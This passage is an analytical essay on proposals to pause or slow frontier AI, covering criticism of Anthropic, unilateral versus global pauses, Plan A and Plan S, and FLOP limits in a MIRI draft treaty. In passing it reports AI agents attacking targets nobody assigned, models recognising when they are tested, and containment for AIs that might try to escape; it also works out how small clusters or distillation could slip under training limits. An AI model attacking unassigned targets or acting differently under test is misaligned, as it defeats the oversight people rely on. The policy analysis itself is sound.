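Critics made the charge about credibility most loudly on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signers accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Safetywashing*. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

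More than a thousand people had signed within a week. The signatories included Nate Soares of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so they can hardly all have wanted the same remedy. The breadth of the coalition shows how much trust Anthropic has lost, but it is weaker evidence that the company's safety work has held back regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more specific example of the company's lobbying. It describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that was stronger than a rival proposal in some respects and weaker in others, and would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than nothing.

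This argument holds even if the companies' warnings are sincere, because a sincere safety team can still make an unsafe company look better. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to the industry are just as concerned.

### Cautious people in capabilities jobs

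Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought the safety work was genuine but inadequate given the pressure on it. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

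Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up equity that would have vested two months later, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

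Coxon feared superintelligence and still helped to build its predecessors. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so there are probably others like Coxon. To measure how much such people speed the race, one would need to know how many of them would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work, and how good their replacements would have been. A company that can pay very high salaries will usually find somebody, but the strongest researchers are harder to replace, and a reputation for safety may help to recruit them.

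### If one company left

Anthropic tells its critics that it wants to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because one of them has shown that a careful developer can succeed commercially. It also argues that developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research while less careful firms moved ahead. This case has some merit. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's scaling policy with prompting it to build much stronger defences against people who try to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have built similar ones.

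Outsiders can study frontier models without building any, which weakens the argument that safety research requires building them. The UK AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos 5 attacking a real software project, and METR critiqued Anthropic's risk report in detail. But such work depends on access, and Anthropic decided how much of its internal evidence METR could publish.

Suppose superintelligence is 36 months away and Anthropic is one month ahead of the next company. If the companies make progress independently, Anthropic leaving the race would delay superintelligence by a month. If three leading companies contribute equally to a common stock of ideas, losing one could cut the pace by a third, and the remaining work would take 54 months, a delay of 18. But that assumes Anthropic's researchers, chips and investors would leave the field with it, and many would go to its rivals. The delay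 would probably be much closer to one month than to 18, unless Anthropic's departure persuaded others to stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a conditional pause aimed at persuading them, in which a company resumes training if others do not follow.

A small lead also weakens the case for Anthropic. Scott Alexander has defended keeping a fallback he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Even if AI by then made alignment research five times as fast, a month would allow only five months' worth of work at today's pace. A company whose departure would hardly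 slow the race would also gain little safety from a slight lead. Anthropic's better defence is its influence on other companies and on law, which CA23 thinks has probably improved some competitors' practices.

### When research both helps and hurries

Suppose safety research at the companies takes *a* years off the time needed to solve alignment and *t* years off the time until superintelligence. The research improves the odds of solving alignment first if *a* is greater than *t*. Research that saves two years on alignment and brings superintelligence six months closer is therefore worth doing, even though it speeds the race. But if alignment needs forty years and superintelligence is four years away, alignment would still come more than thirty-four years too late with the same research. Nobody has good estimates of *a* or *t*, and they must vary widely between projects. A better way to make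 chatbots follow instructions probably has a larger *t* than a better way to catch a model sabotaging its own safety tests.

So even if all four mechanisms are real, it does not follow that the companies should dismiss their safety researchers. They might keep releasing products and racing without the people most likely to notice a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, which is a stronger objection to capabilities work than to safety research. An enforced global halt would make *t* much smaller, because companies could no longer use the profits from better-behaved models to build more powerful ones. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but work that needs a more capable model would have to wait.

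## Choosing between a pause, a slowdown and an indefinite halt

Giving alignment researchers more time requires deciding how much time to give them and who must stop developing frontier AI. The table lists eight answers. Plan A and Plan S are competing plans from the debate around the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario running to 2040.

| Option | Who stops | For how long | What ends it | Who proposes it |
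|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (March 2023) | Every lab training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The time runs out | Signers of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute |
| Pause as long as the leaders' lead ("Plan C") | The leading companies that take alignment seriously | Weeks or months | A less careful rival is about to catch up | Scott Alexander, as a fallback |
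| Unilateral stop | One company | Open-ended | In the conditional version, rivals' failure to follow | Some campaigners; Geoffrey Irving (conditional version) |
| Waiting period (November 2026) | Nobody stops, but companies may not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | The wait expires, unless an agency extends it | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
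| Plan A | The US and China, then other countries, slow down together | About ten years to superintelligence | Very high confidence in alignment | AI Futures Project |
| Plan S | The same countries stop capability growth outright | At least three to five years, then slow scaling | Very strong agreement that going on is safe | Critics of Plan A |
| Superintelligence Statement (October 2025) | Anyone developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Future of Life Institute and tens of thousands of signers |
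| MIRI draft agreement (November 2025) | All countries, including those that refuse to join | Unlimited | People know how to go on safely | MIRI |

People often argue about a pause without agreeing on who would pause. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps describing a deal under which the United States and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. That reply is a serious objection to a stop by one country, but an opponent of a mutual stop would have to argue that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

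### Why halt advocates reject short stops

Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. His colleague Rob Bensinger was milder in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, calling a voluntary, temporary moratorium an obviously good idea but one that would not by itself noticeably improve humanity's odds.

A pause of any fixed length may be too short, because nobody knows how long alignment research will take. Suppose the research will finish late, by anything from one month to a hundred years, and each doubling of the delay is equally likely. A six-month pause would then be long enough about 25 percent of the time, a five-year pause 58 percent, and a thirty-year pause 83 percent. These odds are invented, but they fit a problem whose length nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. On these odds, a six-month pause is worth having even though it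 would usually be too short.

A pause can also delay powerful AI by less than the length of the pause. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that progress may partly catch up afterwards, so powerful AI would arrive a little later but the last, most dangerous stretch would go by faster. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the first training run after a six-month pause could get about 1.7 times as much out of the same chips.

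Some people would want a long pause even if alignment were solved quickly. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai lists dangers that do not involve an AI takeover, such as mistreatment of conscious AI systems, concentration of power, and manipulation of people by AI. He thinks at least one of them will probably require a pause of several decades, because progress on it depends on hard philosophical questions such as the nature of consciousness.

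Halt advocates also doubt that anyone would know when to slow down or stop. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities the model will gain. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver needs to stop the car, because slowing to 50 does not avert the danger when the driver has no idea where the edge is.

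The comparison is partly right, but it assumes that the driver sees nothing before the edge. People did see the hacking incidents of 2026, and were alarmed by them. A slower approach gives people more time to react to such signs, which helps a lot if the signs come early enough but very little if the first dangerous model appears without warning.

Advocates of a halt want to stop well short of the danger because a model can do harm inside the company that trained it, before any release. Thieves can also copy its weights, and a later government ban can't erase what its builders learned. The Superintelligence Statement leaves a loophole, since a developer can always maintain that its next model will not yet be superintelligent. MIRI's draft sets its limits on training well below superintelligence.

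Critics once objected, with good reason, that stopping early would leave researchers with nothing useful to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* describes the years before GPT-3 as a kind of pause, in which the alignment community had no general system to experiment on and produced mostly theory and toy experiments. Amodei gave a similar reason for calling the 2023 letter premature. He reportedly said that studying alignment on the models of that time felt like learning human psychology from bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The objection is much weaker now, because models that hack other companies and recognise when someone is testing them offer researchers years of work, and a halt would leave those models available.

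### What a waiting period would buy

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted to go more slowly. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for a commitment to do so. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Ball, Amodei had changed his mind because AI was getting better at building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack.

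*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or even a training run. A mandatory waiting period would affect speed most directly. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

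In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what these waits would achieve. His model of AI progress gives the following median delays, all very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days after every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
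| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are small because the company's researchers keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra help that the newest one would have given them. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. In Lifland's model, that postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

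In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concludes that he had been too generous in September and that Anthropic's offer is like slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the capability level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, a short time for a problem that researchers have worked on for over twenty years. Lifland is more favourable, supporting most of Amodei's legislation and seeing value in practising a wait before anyone needs a longer one.

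Amodei still rejects a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland answers that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a domestic speed limit cannot be enough. If many years are necessary, Lifland is right, and a country that wants such a long slowdown has to bargain with its main rival.

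### Plan A and Plan S

Plan A begins with such a bargain, in which the United States and China move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. After a pause of about a year, companies resume training and selling models under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In about five years the models match top human experts, and the ceiling stays there for a while. Huge numbers of these AI experts then work on alignment inside data centres designed to contain them even if some try to escape. Superintelligence comes about five years later, once people have very high confidence in alignment. Alexander, who had a small part in writing the plan, treats the last date as flexible in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A*. If trustworthy AIs said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that time.

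Under Plan S, nobody trains a more capable AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. In the version Plan A's designers like best, the stop lasts at least three to five years, and scaling then resumes more slowly than in Plan A. Lifland also counts the MIRI draft agreement, which has no end date, as a form of Plan S.

Lifland thinks either plan would be far better than the present race. He prefers Plan A mainly because he does not expect a deal to last. He puts the chance that it will dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent, with wide error bars and the two kinds of failure about equally likely. If the deal ends after three years, under Plan A better AIs will already have done a lot of alignment research and helped governments make decisions, while under Plan S the world will have gained the three years but much less else.

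Taken at its midpoint, 37.5 percent, and held constant, this estimate is very bad news for anyone planning a halt of several decades. The chance that the deal is still working after n periods of five years is

0.625ⁿ,

which gives 39 percent after ten years and 6 percent after thirty. Half of all such deals would have failed within about seven and a half years. A halt that is indefinite on paper would in practice be a pause whose length nobody had chosen.

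The risk may fall over time, however, because weak agreements tend to fail early and those that last are mostly strong. Suppose negotiators cannot tell whether they have made a fragile deal, with a 65 percent risk of failure in each five-year period, or a sturdy one, with a 10 percent risk. If the two are equally likely, the risk over the first five years is again 37.5 percent, but it is much lower in later years if the deal survives.

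| Chance that the deal still works after | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 37.5% risk in every period | 62.5% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| Equal odds of a fragile or a sturdy deal | 62.5% | 47% | 34% | 27% |

Arms control agreements have varied in how long they last. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023. While an AI agreement was in force, inspectors would gain experience and governments might get used to the rules.

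The risk would also grow over time for other reasons. Alexander reports that the plan's forecasters expect inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. They estimate that a country secretly training on the remaining 1.5 percent would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so countries would have more reason to suspect each other in year fifteen than in year two. Chips and methods would also improve until a dangerous model no longer needed a huge data centre, and inspection would then stop working. Meanwhile, the voters and leaders who remembered the original alarm would retire.

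Even if Lifland's estimate is right, the choice also depends on how much alignment research each plan allows before superintelligence if a deal fails. Suppose a deal collapses at the end of its sixth year. Under Plan A, the world has had AI experts for one year, and an unrestrained race from there to superintelligence takes, say, six months. Under Plan S, the race starts from today's models and takes three years, with AI experts available only in the last six months. Count a year of ordinary alignment research as one unit, and suppose AI experts multiply that by m. Plan A then yields 5 + 1.5m units before superintelligence, and Plan S yields 8.5 + 0.5m. Plan A yields more only if m is greater than 3.5.

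Lifland would expect m to be far above that. Some critics of Plan A think it could be lower, because the tasks AI does well, or seems likely to do well soon, are not the ones that slow down the best alignment research. The calculation also omits the risk that the AI experts themselves cause a catastrophe while the deal is in force, which counts only against Plan A.

Critics focus more on whether regulators and companies could run Plan A well. Regulators would have to decide repeatedly, for years, whether the next rise in the ceiling was safe, and nobody knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones. Dozens of companies would have to apply the best available precautions every time, though companies have already used training methods that make a model's written reasoning less reliable evidence of its intentions. Doing all this well would take a much better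 government than the ones we have. A plain ban on new training would require fewer judgments, and the bans on human cloning and the long stagnation of nuclear power are rough precedents.

A plain stop may also be easier to defend politically. "No new training" is a clear line, and both sides can see when someone crosses it. Once countries have agreed to move the line every year, they have no obvious place to hold it, and they are arguing about it when capabilities that could give one side control over the other are within reach. Lifland grants that the opening phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong. But he suspects that its deal would be more likely to fail, because better AI would help people invent ways to keep an agreement stable. He is not confident of this, since rapid progress could also be destabilising.

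Another worry is that a complete stop might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an AI winter, and that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear bizarre and compares it to a person on fire not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She seems right that people would not forget about a technology this valuable. Investors might take years to come back, but Plan S is meant to cause a delay of years.

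On present evidence, Plan S looks like the safer choice for the first few years, mainly because it depends less on regulators making many good decisions in a row. The case for Plan A gets stronger if today's models turn out to greatly speed up alignment research, or if the deal starts to weaken. Governments would not have to choose at first, because both plans start with the same verified agreement and the same stop.

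### Whether one company should stop alone

A verified agreement may never come, and in the autumn of 2026 people who wanted one disagreed about what a worried company should do in the meantime. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) started the dispute on 31 October. SURA is Alexander's name for the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others don't, their employees should resign even from alignment jobs, and worried countries should restrict AI even if China races on.

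Alexander's first choice is a global pause, preferably for decades. He uses "Plan A" loosely for any such pause, including Plan S. He objects to unilateral stops because they rule out the fallback, Plan C, in which a careful company uses its lead to do alignment research with nearly superintelligent AIs. A company that has already left the race has no lead to use. He says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety expected to need the fallback, and that newcomers have hardly heard of it.

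Whether he is right depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose a global deal has a 20 percent chance of happening, and humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving if it does. Without a deal, the fallback gives a 30 percent chance of survival, or 20 percent if the careful companies have stopped. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a deal from 20 percent to more than 31 percent. But if the fallback gives a 5 percent chance of survival, or 3 percent without the careful companies, raising the chance of a deal by about two percentage points is enough. Someone with Alexander's view of alignment therefore has much more reason to protect the fallback than someone with MIRI's.

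Mowshowitz replied two days later. He accepts what he calls Alexander's best point, that a global deal probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on the fallback. But he denies that stopping must damage the fallback. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could, but that reasonable ones probably help even in those futures, and that people who resign from the major labs and raise the alarm plainly get attention. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece built around a fictional pause by the company, similarly relies on others reacting. It calls it far from obvious that rivals would simply carry on after the industry's most valuable safety-minded firm had stopped and said why. No frontier company has ever tried this, so both sides are guessing how others would react.

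On 3 November Irving objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's conditional version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work, so it keeps its people and income. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and can adapt the definition as others join.

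This answers much of Alexander's objection, because a company that can resume if nobody follows loses some of its lead but keeps most of its ability to use the fallback. Yet the lead may be only a few weeks, and a pause long enough to influence governments could easily use it up. Irving also concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

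Other critics think the calculation leaves out what is wrong with racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin appeals to a principle Alexander himself made popular, that we should prefer methods that work better for people who are in the right than for people who are in the wrong. Building the strongest AI first fails this test, unlike honest argument, because anybody can do it while believing they are the good side. Alexander answered that he favours mutual bargains too, but that the better side should not surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

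*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had broken up the cartels' plot would hardly reward the citizens. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians if it wins, but a careful company that wins the AI race protects people only if its alignment work succeeds in the time left. Alexander's analogies are therefore persuasive to the extent that the reader already trusts the fallback.

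Lifland's advice to the United States resembles Irving's advice to a company. He thinks the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. American officials would face a larger version of Irving's problem of ambiguous evidence, because they would have to decide whether China, while still talking, was negotiating in earnest or stalling.

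## Setting a limit on training

A ban on new frontier training must define the training it forbids. Halt advocates would rather ban dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, it may be impossible to contain the model, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The main proposals therefore limit the number of operations in a training run.

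### Counting operations instead of abilities

A developer can calculate the total FLOP of a planned training run before starting it, so a FLOP limit is hard to cross by accident. An inspector can check that total against the number of chips and the hours they ran. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap hindered work on bigger warheads without requiring anyone to judge each design.

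FLOP is only a rough guide to danger, though. With better data or methods, a small training run can produce a stronger model than a large one. Forecasts of a model's prediction errors hold only while methods and data stay the same, and nobody can say what error rate corresponds to an ability to do AI research. MIRI admits that no one knows how many operations training a superintelligence would take, and calls its own limit a "gamble".

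Tests of ability could still help adjust the limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause because the tests miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They would, however, lower the FLOP limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. If a score that once took 10²⁴ FLOP now took a quarter of that, the limit could fall to a quarter too. But regulators would learn about a better technique only after somebody had used it, so the original limit needs a generous safety margin.

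### The limits in the MIRI draft

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may do it without telling the authorities |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs approval first, and inspectors watch the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

To train in the middle band, a developer must show the coalition's technical body all the code and data and estimate the run's total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can halt a run that shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe. Either country can veto these exceptions.

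A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost around a million dollars in 2025, and was already small by the standards of the leading companies. The table compares the limit with some well-known models. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 come from Scher and colleagues, those for Claude Mythos 5 from the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, and most of the others from the research group Epoch AI. The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5 are educated guesses, because Anthropic does not publish the actual numbers.

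| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |

The estimate for Mythos 5 is at least plausible. *My picture of the present in AI* reaches the same total by assuming a company used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

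Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI used the same figure. Safety regulation would have started at 10²¹ FLOP, and a conference would have reviewed the moratorium limit at least once a year. That treaty was stricter than MIRI's draft in that it banned the possession and use of models above the limit as well as their development. People would have had to give up GPT-4, whereas MIRI's draft lets them keep using every existing model. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could realistically have collected all the copies.

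MIRI's version is also less strict than it looks, because methods improved in the two years between the drafts. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 could achieve what took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2023.

### What sixteen chips can do

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so its limits make sense only if such a cluster cannot do much harm. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on the 16-bit numbers that training commonly uses. Sixteen of them, working at half their peak speed, perform

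16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so using 8-bit numbers lets a developer train faster but doesn't raise the limit.

A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with one cluster would need a long time. The limit on further training of existing models gives much less protection. Someone with a downloaded model and sixteen chips, about half a million dollars' worth of hardware, could reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Ten such clusters linked over the internet could in principle finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, though slow connections would slow them down somewhat.

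The limit would barely delay a country with a large data centre, so inspectors have to watch what the chips are doing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs the size of GPT-4's the biggest site could complete each month. At that pace, the site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two hours.

### How quickly better methods erode the limit

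Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in five years, and a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one that had taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP five years earlier. That is about half of what Grok 3 took and probably more than Claude Opus 4 took. If the threefold rate is right, the limit would hold new models to roughly the level of 2025 until the end of the decade, even without restrictions on research into better methods.

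However, the threefold figure covers only pretraining, and only models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2, derived from the falling price of running open-weight models (those anyone can download) that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the levels were combined. It forecast a fall of about twentyfold for the following year.

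The next table repeats the calculation at several of these rates. It also shows how long smaller runs would take to match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2026.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10²⁴ run could match after five years | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches 10²⁷ | Years until a 10²² run matches 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 17 |
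| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ | 3 | 5 |
| 20 times | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 7.8 × 10³² | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The largest numbers are speculative, because no one has trained anything near 10²⁹ FLOP and a rate measured over two hectic years may not last for five. The last column matters most for a treaty, because anyone with 16 chips can complete a 10²² FLOP run in a week. At threefold a year, such a run could produce a model like the best of 2026 after a decade. At tenfold, it could do so after five years, which is shorter than the halt MIRI has in mind.

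The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely say how much computation they used. Epoch AI adds that one of its earlier papers assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and that dropping this assumption might make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large runs much more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is like this, a cap on the size of runs would also slow the gain from better methods. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they are weak evidence about runs a million times larger.

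Better data may explain much of the rest, which is a bigger problem for a halt. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities using 3 percent of the training computation. If a halt leaves the strongest models in use, developers could still train small models on their answers. Inspectors could refuse a distillation run in the middle band, but nobody would check one below 10²² FLOP.

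Negotiators could respond by lowering the limits over time. To keep the ban as strict as it was in November 2025, they would have had to lower its limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ by November 2026 at the threefold rate, or to 10²³ at the tenfold rate. The head of the technical body could make an urgent reduction immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could let the ban weaken by withholding consent. The limit also has a floor, because a ban much below 10²² FLOP would cover runs that small unmonitored clusters finish in days. The limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in about four years at the threefold rate and two years at the tenfold rate. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI methods.

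### More thinking instead of more training

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the total computation used to train it. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine limits based on training.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a MIRI fellowship, used published benchmark results to test whether more inference can make up for less training. To score 70 percent on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP had to write 1.6 million tokens (word fragments), about 14 times the 111,000 needed by models trained with ten times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training usually needs closer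 to 25 times the inference. At that rate, a model at the legal limit would need more than 15,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It probably could not match that model at all, because the scores stopped rising after a certain amount of inference.

This makes a sudden leap by a small model unlikely, but long thinking can also produce training data. A model can work on a problem for a long time, and a second model of the same size can then learn to reach the same answer quickly. The second model can then think for a long time and teach a third. Ruiloba Portilla finds this loop harder to dismiss, because the cost of running a model to reach a given score on a standard set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. The draft's definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters. It does not clearly cover the computation another model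 uses to generate the training data, and a treaty should.

### Models that can help to build their successors

The most serious difficulty is that the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues meant the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, so they were willing to let people keep running existing models. Anyone with an AI that can do this research can keep it running while it finds more efficient methods, and each discovery reduces the size of the training run needed for the next model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would then have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

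By late 2026 the leading models were some way past that point. Going by the November reports from METR and OpenAI, they were speeding up research considerably but still needed people for much of it. The Washington think tank IFP takes the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which it says over 1,300 people signed, to mean that the companies are close to *fully* automating the work.

Import AI (2026) describes Locus, a system from the startup Intology that improves open-weight models through further training. Locus scored higher than any of the leading companies' agents on a benchmark of this skill and, when given huge amounts of computation, beat the human baseline. So AI can now do much of the work of strengthening a downloaded model, which is also the kind of training that small unmonitored clusters can do most easily.

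Whether models have already crossed the line depends partly on where it is drawn, and Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) draws it early. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett of Mechanize who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book.) It calls a model catastrophically dangerous if the model could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to develop one that could, or could be modified to do either. The best models of late 2026 probably meet that definition, at least for anyone who thinks Anthropic's present research is leading towards superintelligence. They do not yet qualify if the test is whether AI can carry on frontier research without people. A treaty drafted now should use the stricter definition for the strongest models, because they could meet both within a year or so.

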